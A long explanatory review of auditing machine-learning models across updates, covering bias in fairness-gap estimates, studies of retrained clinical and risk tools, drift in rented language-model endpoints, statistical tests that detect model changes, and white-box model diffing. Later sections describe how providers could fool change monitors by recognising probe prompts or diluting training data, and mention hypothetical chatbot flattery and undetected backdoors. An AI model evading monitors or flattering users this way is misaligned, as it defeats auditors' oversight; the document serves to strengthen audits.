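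Comparing an updated model with a frozen copy can't show what would have happened without the update if the system influences its own data. A frozen predictive policing model, for example, would have sent patrols elsewhere, which would have produced different crime records.

### Why absolute values distort the estimate

Suppose a model treats two groups identically. One sample might show a gap of +2 points and the next a gap of −2. These average to zero, but an auditor who averages their absolute values will report a 2-point gap that doesn't exist.

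In Ceross and Zhu's main example, the frozen model has a true-positive rate of 50% in both groups. The updated model has 50% in one group and 55% in the other, so the true change is +5 points. The auditor has 500 real positives from the smaller group in each period and 2,000 from the larger one. The frozen model's measured gap then has a standard deviation of:

√(0.25/500 + 0.25/2,000) = 0.025, or 2.5 points

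The average absolute value of a roughly normal quantity centred on zero is about 0.8 standard deviations, which is 2 points here. The updated model's gap is two standard deviations from zero, so its measured value rarely has the wrong sign and is almost unbiased. The auditor therefore subtracts about 2 points too many, and the expected estimate is +3.05.

| Real positives per period (smaller group, larger group) | Frozen gap overstated by | Updated gap overstated by | Expected estimate of a true +5 |
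|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 100 | 8.93 | 4.79 | +0.86 |
| 100, 400 | 4.46 | 1.13 | +1.67 |
| 500, 2,000 | 1.99 | 0.04 | +3.05 |

Averaging over more periods doesn't reduce the bias. With ten periods, the standard deviation falls to 31.6% of its value for one period, but the expected estimate remains +3.05, so the auditor becomes more confident in the wrong number. Adding cases within each period does reduce the bias, but slowly. It would take a hundred times as many cases to reduce the frozen model's error from 2 points to 0.2. The bias can also make an update look less beneficial than it was. If the two models in the example changed places, a true reduction of 5 points would appear as 3.05. An auditor can avoid some of this by also reporting each gap with its sign, since the signed estimates are unbiased.

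The problem grows with the number of groups. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) showed that common summaries, such as the difference between the best-served and worst-served groups, are too high on average when samples are limited. In a standard income dataset, some combinations of race and gender contain fewer than 50 people. Differences between groups in that dataset that had looked statistically significant were no longer significant after Lum and colleagues corrected for the bias.

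### More firm conclusions, and more wrong ones

Auditors normally report an interval around the estimate, built so that 95% of such intervals should contain the true value. The share that actually do is the method's coverage. Ceross and Zhu draw conclusions from the interval using a decision margin of half a point. The result counts as a reduction if the whole interval lies below −0.5, an increase if it all lies above +0.5, and a difference within the margin if it all lies between −0.5 and +0.5. Otherwise the audit is inconclusive.

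They compared several ways of constructing the interval, two of which use the same calculations. Both draw new samples from the audited cases, with replacement, and recalculate D 10,000 times. The percentile method takes the range [L, U] that contains the middle 95% of the results. The basic method reflects that range around the original estimate D̂:

[2D̂ − U, 2D̂ − L]

The two intervals have the same width, and they coincide when the recalculated values spread evenly around the estimate. Absolute values make the spread uneven. In one audit that Ceross and Zhu picked to illustrate the problem, the true change was an increase of 2.1 points, but the estimate was −1.9. The percentile interval ran from −3.2 to +1.6, which is inconclusive. The basic interval ran from −5.4 to −0.6, so the audit would have reported a reduction. (When they repeated the calculation with five million draws, the upper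 end was too close to −0.5 to classify.)

To find out how often this happens, they simulated a population in which the true change can be calculated. One person in five belonged to the smaller group, and the relationship between people's characteristics and the outcome gradually changed in that group. A simple model, a logistic regression, learned from 5,000 people and was then refitted three times over ten periods. Ceross and Zhu took 20 such histories and audited each 100 times, with 1,250 new cases per period. For true-positive rates, the 2,000 audits gave these results:

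| | Percentile | Basic |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 92.20% | 84.55% |
| Correct firm conclusions | 78 | 376 |
| Wrong firm conclusions | 3 | 43 |
| Wrong conclusions that reported a reduction | 0 | 13 |
| Inconclusive audits | 1,919 | 1,581 |
| Wrong share of firm conclusions | 3.7% | 10.3% |

An owner who wanted a firm answer would prefer the basic method, but about one in ten of its firm answers would be wrong. A third method, which resampled fewer cases, gave an even larger number of firm conclusions (508 correct and 64 wrong), but its coverage was only 78.55%.

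The percentile method isn't always better. In the example with a true change of +5, its intervals contained the true value in only 12% of audits, compared with 69% for the basic method. Yet 58% of the percentile audits correctly reported an increase, and none reported anything false. This is possible because an interval such as +1 to +4 excludes the true value but is still entirely above zero. Ceross and Zhu don't recommend one method for all audits, and their histories came from one simulator and one simple kind of model.

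Using larger samples was a safer way to improve the results. With 1,250 cases per period, only about 110 were real positives from the smaller group, and the percentile method reached a correct firm conclusion in 4% of audits. With 20,000 cases, it reached a correct firm conclusion in 57% of audits and a wrong one in 0.1%.

### What updates did to real gaps

The longest comparison of updated and frozen models, *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), used records of 1.74 million operations in US veterans' hospitals from 2013 to 2023. Davis, Dorn and colleagues trained models on the first year's data to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They then compared a frozen copy of each model with one that they updated whenever its predicted risks drifted too far from the observed rates across all patients.

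The accuracy gap between women and men grew in all three frozen models. Updating returned the gap to nearly its original size in the readmission model, slowed its growth in the death model and made no difference in the pneumonia model. The pneumonia model also developed a growing accuracy gap between Black and White patients. Updating improved the model's results for both groups but did not close this gap. These updates only recalibrated the models' scores without refitting the models, so full retraining could have larger effects.

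Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, tested full retraining. Their models predicted which weeks would bring repeated episodes of severe high blood sugar for 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes. The table gives the average gap in true-positive rates, in percentage points, under four policies:

| Groups compared | No retraining | Latest data only | Random sample of past data | All past data |
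|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 21 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Age | 16 | 17 | 13 | 12 |
| Caregiver's education | 25 | 20 | 15 | 17 |
| Caregiver's income | 19 | 19 | 17 | 17 |

Training on only the latest data produced the smallest gap between the sexes, although Bilionis and colleagues conclude that it consistently widens gaps. The results show more clearly that retraining on all past data gave smaller gaps than leaving the model unchanged. Each of the four datasets had fewer than 200 people, so sampling error probably inflates every figure, and differences of a few points may be due to chance.

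The US federal prison system uses a tool called PATTERN to score prisoners on their likelihood of reoffending, and those in the lower-risk categories can earn extra time credits towards early release. After reviewers found errors in the scoring, the Justice Department rebuilt the tool. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) states that the new version "neither exacerbated nor solved" the racial differences. At the same score, Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners were less likely to reoffend than White prisoners, so the tool overstated their risk by comparison. The same pattern appeared among 40,293 people released in the 2019 fiscal year, whose data earlier reviews had not used.

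The department also raised the cut-off between low and medium risk in April 2022. According to the National Institute of Justice's *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2023), this reduced most racial disparities in who qualified for the extra credits but did not correct the unequal predictions. An audit would therefore have found an improvement in the risk categories but not in the scores. Either kind of audit would have relied on rearrests and returns to custody, which depend on police activity just as recorded crime does.

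### Smaller gaps through worse service

A gap between two groups closes if the better-served group's results fall to the level of the other's. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) criticizes this "levelling down" because it makes one group worse off without benefiting the other. Levelling down can happen without any update. In the veterans' study, the frozen pneumonia model's predicted risks became less reliable for men and stayed about as reliable for women, which narrowed the gap. Updating left a wider gap because it helped men more than women, but few patients would prefer the frozen model.

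An update can also leave both groups worse off. In *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict, three hours after patients reach an emergency department, who will need to be admitted to hospital. They retrained one version on the old inputs and another on those inputs plus laboratory results, which only some patients had. Comparing the two separates the effect of the new data from the effect of retraining.

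When each version of the model flagged the riskiest 20% of visits, adding laboratory results raised the share of admitted patients flagged from 35.9% to 38.4%. Among admitted patients who had not yet had tests, the share fell from 18.8% to 4.2%, largely because the model had learned that untested patients tend to be less ill. In this untested group, the share fell from 19.6% to 4.7% for White patients and from 14.2% to 3.9% for Black patients. The racial gap shrank from 5.4 points to 0.8 because the share fell further for White patients, and an auditor who reported only the gap would have recorded an improvement. Siddappa and colleagues largely reversed the drop by giving untested patients their own threshold, which restored their rate to 18.7% and kept the overall rate at 38.1%, although the rate for untested Black patients recovered only to 11.7%.

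Ceross and Zhu found a similar conflict with a model that predicts employment in US Census records. When they counted every record equally, scheduled retraining reduced the average gap in false-positive rates between Black and White people by 0.69 points, but the rate for Black people rose by 0.56 points. When they weighted each record by the number of people it represents, the gap grew by 0.53 points for the same predictions.

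Even equal rates are weak evidence of fairness. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that equal rates can mislead when the data accurately represent a population but reflect existing inequalities in it.

### What the audit report must state

An owner who picks the decision margin after seeing the results can often pick the conclusion. For example, an interval from −0.9 to −0.3 points shows a reduction if the margin is 0.25, is inconclusive if it is 0.5, and shows a difference within the margin if it is 1. Ceross and Zhu therefore want auditors to fix the margin in advance and justify it by the harm that errors do in the application. Auditors should also choose the interval method in advance and explain in the report why it suits the sample.

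The report should also give each group's true-positive and false-positive rates under both models, with the number of cases behind each rate. Readers can then see whether a gap closed because the lower rate rose or the higher rate fell. They also need to know which population the figures describe and how the auditor weighted it, since weighting alone reversed the result in the Census example.

Finally, the report must show that the owner used none of the audited cases for training or for deciding when and how to update. Suppose an owner tries 20 updates, none of which changes the gap, and measures each with a standard error of one point. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will appear to narrow the gap by about 1.9 points. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues warned in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) that reusing one test set easily leads to such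 false improvements.

Enough fresh cases can be hard to collect, however. To get 500 real positives from a group that makes up a fifth of the population, when one person in ten is a real positive, an auditor needs about 25,000 people in every period. Auditors can instead reuse a test set safely if they apply stricter tests. Feng, Pennello and colleagues, a team that included staff of the US Food and Drug Administration, developed corrections for this in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022). The corrections account for the similarity between successive versions of a model. In the team's analyses, they kept the rate of wrongly approved updates under control and approved more of the beneficial ones than earlier corrections did.

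## Audits of models served by an outside provider, and tests that detect a change

A paired audit needs a frozen copy of the original model, and an organization that rents a model over the internet can't keep one. The provider decides when to change or withdraw the model. But regulators and people who object to a decision turn to the customer, because the customer used the model's answers to make that decision. New York City, for example, requires employers to commission a yearly bias audit of their automated hiring tools, even if another company built the underlying model. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, argues that accountability normally assumes that the organization explaining a system also decides when it changes. This assumption fails for a rented model, because the customer has to explain behaviour that the provider can change without notice.

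### Version drift and product drift

A provider can make an audit result outdated through version drift or product drift. Version drift means serving the same model with new hardware, a new safety filter or different default settings. Product drift means withdrawing the model or serving a different one under the same name.

Facchini found documented examples of both version drift and product drift in 2026. The version drift occurred in July, when Anthropic redeployed its model Fable 5 with the same weights and a new safety filter. The product drift was announced on 8 October, when Google said that requests for gemini-3.7-flash now went to gemini-3.8-flash. Facchini had audited gemini-3.7-flash on 14 September, so the audit result applied to requests for that name for at most 24 days.

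Providers usually publish a date for product drift somewhere on their websites. Version drift is harder to trace. OpenAI acknowledges that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that these changes can alter the same model's output, but it gives no dates.

### The same investment decision, a year apart

To find out how long an audit result lasts, Facchini had language models act as a venture capital investor. Each prompt contained a pitch for a start-up and a short profile of its founder, and the model decided whether to invest and how much, in euros. Within each comparison, only the founder's name, pronouns and university varied. The 36 names covered two genders and six origin groups. Three of the six universities were elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua), and three were less prestigious ones in the same countries. Combining the names and universities gives 216 founder profiles,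 and Facchini submitted each profile 25 times, for 5,400 calls per run.

The first wave, in September 2025, tested four models on one pitch. The second, a year later, tested six models on that pitch, and the third, in October 2026, tested six models on six pitches. Over 13 months this came to 46 runs, or 248,400 calls. By the second wave, Facchini could reach only one of the original four models in the same way as before:

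| Model audited in September 2025 | What happened to it | Notice promised | Notice given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | Still served, with shutdown set for 14 January 2027 | 6 months | 3 months |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | Shut down on 1 June 2026 | None stated | 3.5 months |
| Mistral Large 2411 (Mistral) | Retired on 31 May 2026 | 6 months | 3 months |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (hosted by Together AI) | Removed from the pay-per-request service on 14 May 2026 | 2 to 3 weeks | No announcement date found |

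Both companies that promised six months' notice gave about three. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company did not give a reason. Anthropic, whose model joined in the second wave, promises 60 days. All of these periods are shorter than the year between annual audits, and the providers can edit the pages containing the promises at any time. Every contract Facchini read lets the provider change or discontinue the service, and none guarantees a stable model. One person, with help from a language model, classified all 43 passages in this part of the study. Large customers may also have negotiated better terms privately.

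GPT-4.1 offered founders from elite universities €16,950 more on average in the first wave of tests and €12,966 more in the second, a year later. Facchini mainly reports Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the amounts. It fell from 0.47 to 0.37, and was 0.38 when Facchini repeated the test five weeks later. In the first wave, GPT-4.1 also offered founders with French names more than those with White American names (d = 0.30), but this difference had disappeared a year later.

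Each run's 5,400 calls share only 36 names, and a model may favour a particular name for reasons unrelated to gender or origin. The evidence for any one of these changes is therefore weaker than it would be from 5,400 independent calls. When Facchini grouped the calls by name and corrected for testing nine effects, no single change was statistically significant. Taken together, the nine effects changed by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005). An auditor could therefore say that GPT-4.1's pattern of preferences had changed, but not be sure which preference had.

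The preference for elite universities appeared in all 16 runs on the original pitch. In the third wave it appeared in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch, and was statistically significant after correction in 33. But its form varied between models. The old DeepSeek model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and gave those it funded €30,435 more. Its successor funded them 33 points more often, while the difference in the amount given to funded founders fell to €9,403. An auditor who checked only those amounts would have reported a large improvement.

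The choice of units can also reverse the result. From the Mistral model to its successor, d rose from 0.23 to 0.51, although the gap fell from €24,084 to €19,691. The new model's amounts varied much less, so the smaller gap was larger in proportion to the variation.

Facchini concludes that the bias belongs to a whole class of models and persists, while an audit result belongs to one model on one date. Regulators could respond by auditing successive models as a group or by making providers identify the model behind every answer. (Facchini does not claim that the preference is unfair. Education is not a protected characteristic, and the study needed an effect large enough to follow over time.)

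The cause of GPT-4.1's change is an inference, because Facchini's program did not record which model answered in the first wave, and OpenAI's usage records no longer go back that far. The prompt files from both years are identical, so the prompts can't explain the change. But OpenAI might have changed how it served GPT-4.1 or served a different model under the same name. Facchini also completed the theory after collecting the first two waves, so those waves can only show that the data are consistent with it. However, Facchini predicted before the third wave that the preference would appear across different pitches.

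Facchini repeated each run only once, so nobody knows how much these models vary when the provider changes nothing. Over five weeks, the elite preference rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in Claude Fable 5.1 and fell from 0.34 to 0.17 in GPT-5.6 Sol. Both shifts are larger than GPT-4.1's shift over a year. GPT-5.6 Sol changed nearly as much within a single run, from 0.27 in the first half to 0.42 in the second, which Facchini interprets as instability rather than drift. The label on Claude's answers did not change between the runs, so labelling every answer would not have explained Claude's shift.

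### Changed answers and changed ability

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known study of such changes, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, which OpenAI offered separately, on several tasks. One task was to say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, and half of them were. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while the older GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

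The June version of GPT-4 called about 99% of the numbers composite (not prime), so its score depended almost entirely on the mix of questions. By the study's figures, it would have scored about 2% on primes alone and nearly 100% on composites alone. The first version of the study had tested only primes. According to TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (2023), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found no decline. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) concluded that there was evidence that the model responded differently to certain prompts, but none that it had lost ability.

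The balanced test addresses part of this criticism, since a model that always gave the same answer could not have scored 84%. But the prompt in that test told the model to think step by step. The March version wrote 638 characters on average, while the June version wrote four, usually just its answer. Without the instruction, March scored 59.6% and June 51.0%. The decline was 33 points with the instruction and 9 without it, so most of the larger decline came from the June version's failure to work through the steps. A business whose software relied on that instruction would still have lost accuracy. An auditor who finds such a decline should try other prompts before reporting that the model has lost an ability.

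*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a more recent case in which researchers tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The paper also notes that when Chen and colleagues put the same questions to the same model version again, its answers differed at rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. A test for change has to allow for this ordinary variation.

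### Checking repeatedly without multiplying false alarms

Suppose an auditor compares a model with its original answers every day, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If nothing changes and the daily results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is:

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%

Farran points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) that any test designed for a single use will eventually give a false alarm if an auditor keeps repeating it. *Who Drifted* (2026) applied an ordinary test repeatedly to two datasets in which nothing had changed, and the test gave false alarms in 75% of the sequences from one and 67% from the other.

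Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, avoid this problem by treating the evidence as winnings from a series of bets. The auditor sends each prompt to both the original and the current model, and a scoring program rates a chosen behaviour, such as toxicity, from 0 to 1 in each answer. The auditor starts with imaginary wealth of 1 and bets that the ratings will differ in a particular way. After each prompt:

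new wealth = old wealth × (1 + φ(original's rating) − φ(current model's rating))

The function φ is the betting strategy, which converts a rating into a small positive or negative stake. If the behaviour has not changed, both ratings come from the same distribution, so the two φ terms cancel on average and the bet is fair. In a series of fair bets, the chance of ever multiplying the starting wealth by 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the series lasts. The auditor can check the wealth after every prompt and report a change as soon as it reaches 20 times its starting value, while keeping the chance of a false alarm at or below 5%.

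For example, let each answer be either toxic or clean, with φ = −0.25 for toxic and +0.25 for clean. If only the current model's answer is toxic, wealth grows by a factor of 1.5. If only the original's answer is toxic, wealth halves, and if the answers agree, it stays the same. Suppose an update has raised the toxic share from 10% to 30%, and the two models' answers are independent. The first case then occurs for 27% of prompts and the second for 7%. The average growth in the logarithm of wealth is:

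0.27 × ln(1.5) + 0.07 × ln(0.5) ≈ 0.061 per prompt

Reaching 20 takes about ln(20)/0.061, or 49 prompts. If the toxic share had risen only to 12%, the same stakes would lose money on average. The best stakes for that case are about a fifth as large, and reaching 20 with them would take about 2,900 prompts. The auditor doesn't know the size of the change in advance, so Richter and colleagues use a small neural network as φ and retrain it on earlier results as the test proceeds. Each bet depends only on results that came before it, which keeps the bets fair.

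An auditor may want to ignore small changes. Richter and colleagues therefore divide each factor by exp(ε), where ε is the largest acceptable distance between the two sets of ratings. Within that distance, the average factor before division is at most 1 + ε, which never exceeds exp(ε). The average after division is therefore at most 1, so the auditor still can't expect to profit. An auditor can choose ε by measuring how far the original model's ratings shift when only its sampling settings change.

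The researchers fine-tuned three open models to remove their safety training and saved ten altered versions of each. For the Llama 3 versions closest to the original, the test detected the change within 2,000 prompts in almost 80% of trials. It needed fewer prompts for versions further from the original. When the model had not changed, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%. In a test of translation quality, 100 prompts were enough to distinguish Llama 3 from a stronger translator in nearly every trial.

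The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of tasks unrelated to toxicity, and its answers became more toxic on average. With a strict tolerance, the test detected a change in all five versions every time. The most toxic version, whose training tasks included describing code and detecting stereotypes, was more toxic than a publicly available version deliberately trained to refuse less.

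The test covers only behaviour that a program can score, and Richter and colleagues note that it can miss an isolated change such as a backdoor. If the scoring program is a rented model, a change in it can look like a change in the audited model. The auditor must also collect enough answers from the original model before the provider retires it.

### Comparing an endpoint with the stated model

A customer may instead want to know whether a provider is serving the model it advertises. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, answer this with a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of answers could come from the same source. For an open model, the auditor runs the published weights to get one set and queries the provider's endpoint (the address at which it serves the model) for the other. The test then counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt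 have the same token:

distance = average matches within set 1 + average matches within set 2 − 2 × average matches between the sets

If two answers from the same set match in 12 positions on average, and two from different sets match in 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. To judge whether 6 is large, the auditor can repeatedly shuffle all the answers into two new sets and recalculate the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance of 6 or more, the auditor concludes that the sources differ.

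With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected altered models in a median of 77.4% of trials. The alterations were rounding the weights to save memory and adding a watermark, a hidden pattern in the choice of words. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and flagged 11 of them. Each audit cost less than $1. With a false-alarm rate of at most 1% per endpoint, they would expect to flag fewer than one by chance. The answers from Perplexity's version of one Llama model differed from those produced with Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers did.

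An endpoint that passes the test may still differ from the stated model, since the test missed nearly a quarter of the alterations in a typical trial. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies the test to "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known models, and cautions that passing does not prove a service runs the model it claims to. When the model is closed, the test can compare an endpoint's answers only with that endpoint's earlier answers or with answers from the official service.

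### Cheaper signals of a change

Comparing whole answers is too expensive for hourly checks of many endpoints. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) instead send the single letter "x" and request one token. Some endpoints also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to the most likely tokens. These values fluctuate even when the provider changes nothing, so the method averages each token's value over several requests and tests whether the averages have changed.

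Chauvin and colleagues tested this on five open models with small, known alterations. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the test gives a higher score to an altered model than to an unaltered one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their method scored 0.915, compared with 0.670 for Gao and colleagues' test and 0.878 for a set of algebra questions. Their method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly sampling would cost $0.14, compared with $146 and $332 for the alternatives.

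Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Given how long they monitored each endpoint, that is an average of 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. If changes arrived independently at that rate, an endpoint would have a 42% chance of going a year without one. But rates varied by provider, from 2.2 a year at Fireworks to none at OpenAI. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details.

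Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, they present a method that needs only the model's answers. It looks for "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the model's most likely first token. With the randomness setting at zero, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on these prompts tiny numerical differences can lead it to give either one. A slight change in the weights breaks the tie, and the model then gives only one of the two tokens.

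To find border inputs, which are prompts where two tokens tie as the most likely output, the auditor sends many short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce different answers. The auditor then records 50 answers to each of five such prompts and later sends each prompt three more times. If the two tokens are still equally likely, the three new answers to any one prompt have a 25% chance of being identical, but the chance of this happening on all five prompts is 0.25⁵, or about 1 in 1,000. Fifteen short requests can therefore provide strong evidence that the tokens are no longer tied.

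| Method | Answers needed per check | Result in trials | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural-shift test | About 100 to 2,000 from each version | Almost 80% of the smallest toxicity changes detected | Not reported |
| Model equality test | About 250 from each source | Median of 77.4% of alterations detected | Under $1 per audit |
| Log-probability tracking | 10 single tokens from each version | AUC of 0.915 | $0.14 a year |
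| Border inputs | 15 single tokens | AUC of 0.9 | $2.20 a year |

The trials used different alterations, so the rows are not a ranking. The yearly costs assume hourly requests at GPT-4.1's prices. The researchers searched 131 endpoints and found border inputs on about three quarters of them. They also checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and detected lasting changes in eight. In one case the host, Together AI, had published an explanation that it had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different one with 14 billion.

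### After an alarm

A detected change may come from the provider's software, settings or hardware rather than from a new model. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends 800 short requests every few hours and accumulates evidence in a similar way to the betting test. In trials, it detected changes of model, version, serving software and numerical precision at the next check. A small change in the randomness setting took 18 checks to detect. In December 2025, the monitor flagged an endpoint run by the company Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. Another provider's endpoint for the model Kimi K2 triggered an alarm at nearly every check in November 2025, while the endpoint run by the model's own developer triggered none.

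The size of a detected change does not show whether the change matters. When Gao and colleagues compared endpoints on programming problems, the distance between two endpoints' answers accounted for only about 39% of the variation in their accuracy differences. Some pairs were far apart because both endpoints failed the problems in different ways. A test based on the letter "x" is even less informative about a particular concern, such as whether a model favours graduates of elite universities. When a test signals a change, the auditor has to repeat the original audit's measurement with the same prompts and the same definition of the outcome.

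An auditor could sensibly run the cheap test for changes every hour, follow each alarm with a few hundred prompts on the audited behaviour, and repeat the full audit if that behaviour had changed. Police could check face-search software in a similar way by periodically searching a fixed test database with the same photographs and comparing the scores. A change in the scores would show that the software had changed, but not whether it now made more false matches.

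When the provider has a reason to hide a change, a test that raises no alarm is weaker evidence that the model is unchanged. The monitoring requests are short and always the same, so a provider could recognize them and answer with stored results or the old model. Chauvin and colleagues consider this risky for the provider, because answers to other prompts could reveal the inconsistency. Customers would have to test those other prompts to find it.

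## Examining a model's internals before and after training

A provider that recognizes an auditor's requests can answer them with the old model. An auditor who has the weights can avoid this by running the model independently, but still needs a hash or a proof to confirm that the provider is using those weights. Access to the weights also lets the auditor search for failures that no test question has triggered and compare the model directly with the version it replaced.

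### What the weights add to questions and answers

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need access to a model's internals because otherwise they have to guess which inputs matter, and so tend to miss rare failures.

With the weights, an auditor can calculate where to look. The usual tool is the gradient, a list of numbers showing how much the output moves when each input value rises slightly. Suppose an image classifier's score is a weighted sum of n pixel values. The weights all have the same size v, but some are positive and some negative. The auditor changes every pixel by a tiny amount e. If the directions of the changes are random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by about:

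e × v × √n

If the auditor chooses each direction from the gradient, every change pushes the score the same way, and it moves by:

e × v × n

For an image with 150,528 pixel values, the size used in the VGG-16 problems, the second movement is 388 times as large as the first. Real networks behave roughly like a weighted sum when the changes to the input are small enough. A black-box auditor can estimate the gradient by changing one pixel value at a time, which takes about 150,000 queries per image. An auditor with the weights can compute it with one forward and one backward pass through the network.

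White-box access also lets an auditor check what information a model holds internally. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. A black-box auditor can look for examples, but finding none is only weak evidence that the chatbot doesn't do this. An auditor with access to the model's internal signals, called activations, can train a small classifier (a probe) to predict from them whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the probe fails, the chatbot probably can't tailor its answers to the user's politics, though a more complex probe might have succeeded. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the chatbot uses it.

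Auditors can also fine-tune a copy of the model to see whether a harmful ability that the developer tried to remove comes back after a little training. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see the training data, code and internal test results, which they call "outside-the-box" access. For example, an auditor who learns that everyone who rated a model's answers came from one narrow group has a good idea of which biases to test for.

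### Leaks and secrecy

Developers worry that auditors will leak their models or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses on the developer's servers without copying the weights. They also suggest having auditors work in secure rooms at the developer's offices, much as nuclear inspectors visit facilities. Confidentiality contracts like those in financial auditing would add legal penalties for leaks. It can still be hard to tell which of an auditor's requests are safe to grant. For example, someone given the products of weights and activations might be able to reconstruct the weights. If an activation is 3 and its product with a weight is 6, the weight must be 2. Casper and colleagues therefore want developers to have a procedure for contesting particular requests.

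*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box access carries less risk than deeper access, works on any kind of model, and shows the answers the system would give in practice. Calling it a minimum is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view that it isn't enough. It also helps after an update, because an auditor can put the same questions to the new version even if the developer has changed its architecture, whereas a probe trained on the old model's activations may be useless on the new one.

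### Subtracting the old model from the new one

Model diffing is the study of what changed between two versions of a model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) introduced a simple method, the Activation Difference Lens. To use it, the auditor needs both versions of a language model but no knowledge of the training data.

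The auditor first runs both versions on the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text and records the activations in a middle layer for the first five tokens of each. The next step is to subtract the old activations from the new ones and average the differences at each position. Real activations contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but suppose there were only two, and three texts:

| Text | Old model | New model | Difference |
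|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.0, 4.0) | (1.9, 4.1) | (0.9, 0.1) |
| 2 | (3.0, 0.0) | (4.1, −0.1) | (1.1, −0.1) |
| 3 | (2.0, 2.0) | (3.0, 2.0) | (1.0, 0.0) |
| Average | | | (1.0, 0.0) |

The average, written δ, keeps whatever the training added to every text, while changes specific to one text tend to cancel.

The auditor then translates δ into words. A language model scores each possible next token by comparing its final activation with a stored list of numbers for that token, and the auditor can score δ the same way. If the list for "cake" is (0.9, 0.1) and the list for "river" is (−0.1, 0.9), δ scores 0.9 on "cake" and −0.1 on "river", which suggests that the training data was about cakes. A related technique, Patchscope, inserts δ into a prompt that repeats words and records which word the model produces, and it gave better results than the direct comparison.

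Finally, the auditor adds a multiple of δ to the new model's activations while the model answers unrelated questions, which exaggerates what the training added. When the researchers did this to a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice and asked it for a joke, its answer began, "Triple the risk to make returns?"

The method was tested on 33 models, each fine-tuned on something narrow, such as false facts about baking or a game of hiding a secret word. GPT-5 received the resulting evidence from each model's internals and could send five prompts to both the original and fine-tuned versions. It identified the general aim of the training for 91% of the models and described it in detail for 30%. When GPT-5 had ordinary answers instead of the internal evidence, and could send 50 prompts, these figures were 39% and 1%. One model had acquired a preference for cats after training only on lists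 of numbers, and GPT-5 identified this from the internal evidence without sending a prompt.

### Traces that ordinary updates may not leave

These figures probably overstate how well the method would work on a typical update. When every training example concerns cakes, a model can reduce its average error by shifting towards cakes on all text, whatever the subject. Minder and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the shift. In the example above, this means replacing the new model's first number with the old model's and leaving the second unchanged. Removing the shift made all three models worse at predicting the fine-tuning data and two of them better at predicting ordinary web text. The trace therefore looks like a form of overfitting.

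Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the trace. Adding one unrelated document for every ten on the training topic reduced it considerably. With equal amounts of each, GPT-5's descriptions no longer averaged above 2 out of 5, the grade for identifying only the topic. The three models also learned the false facts less well, though the drop was small for two of them.

Developers already mix old data into new training to keep a model from forgetting what it learned earlier, so a routine update might leave few traces. The broad training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot left few or no detectable traces. A developer who wanted to hide a change could also dilute the new data on purpose. A strong trace is therefore good evidence of narrow training, but an update that leaves a weak trace could still be harmful.

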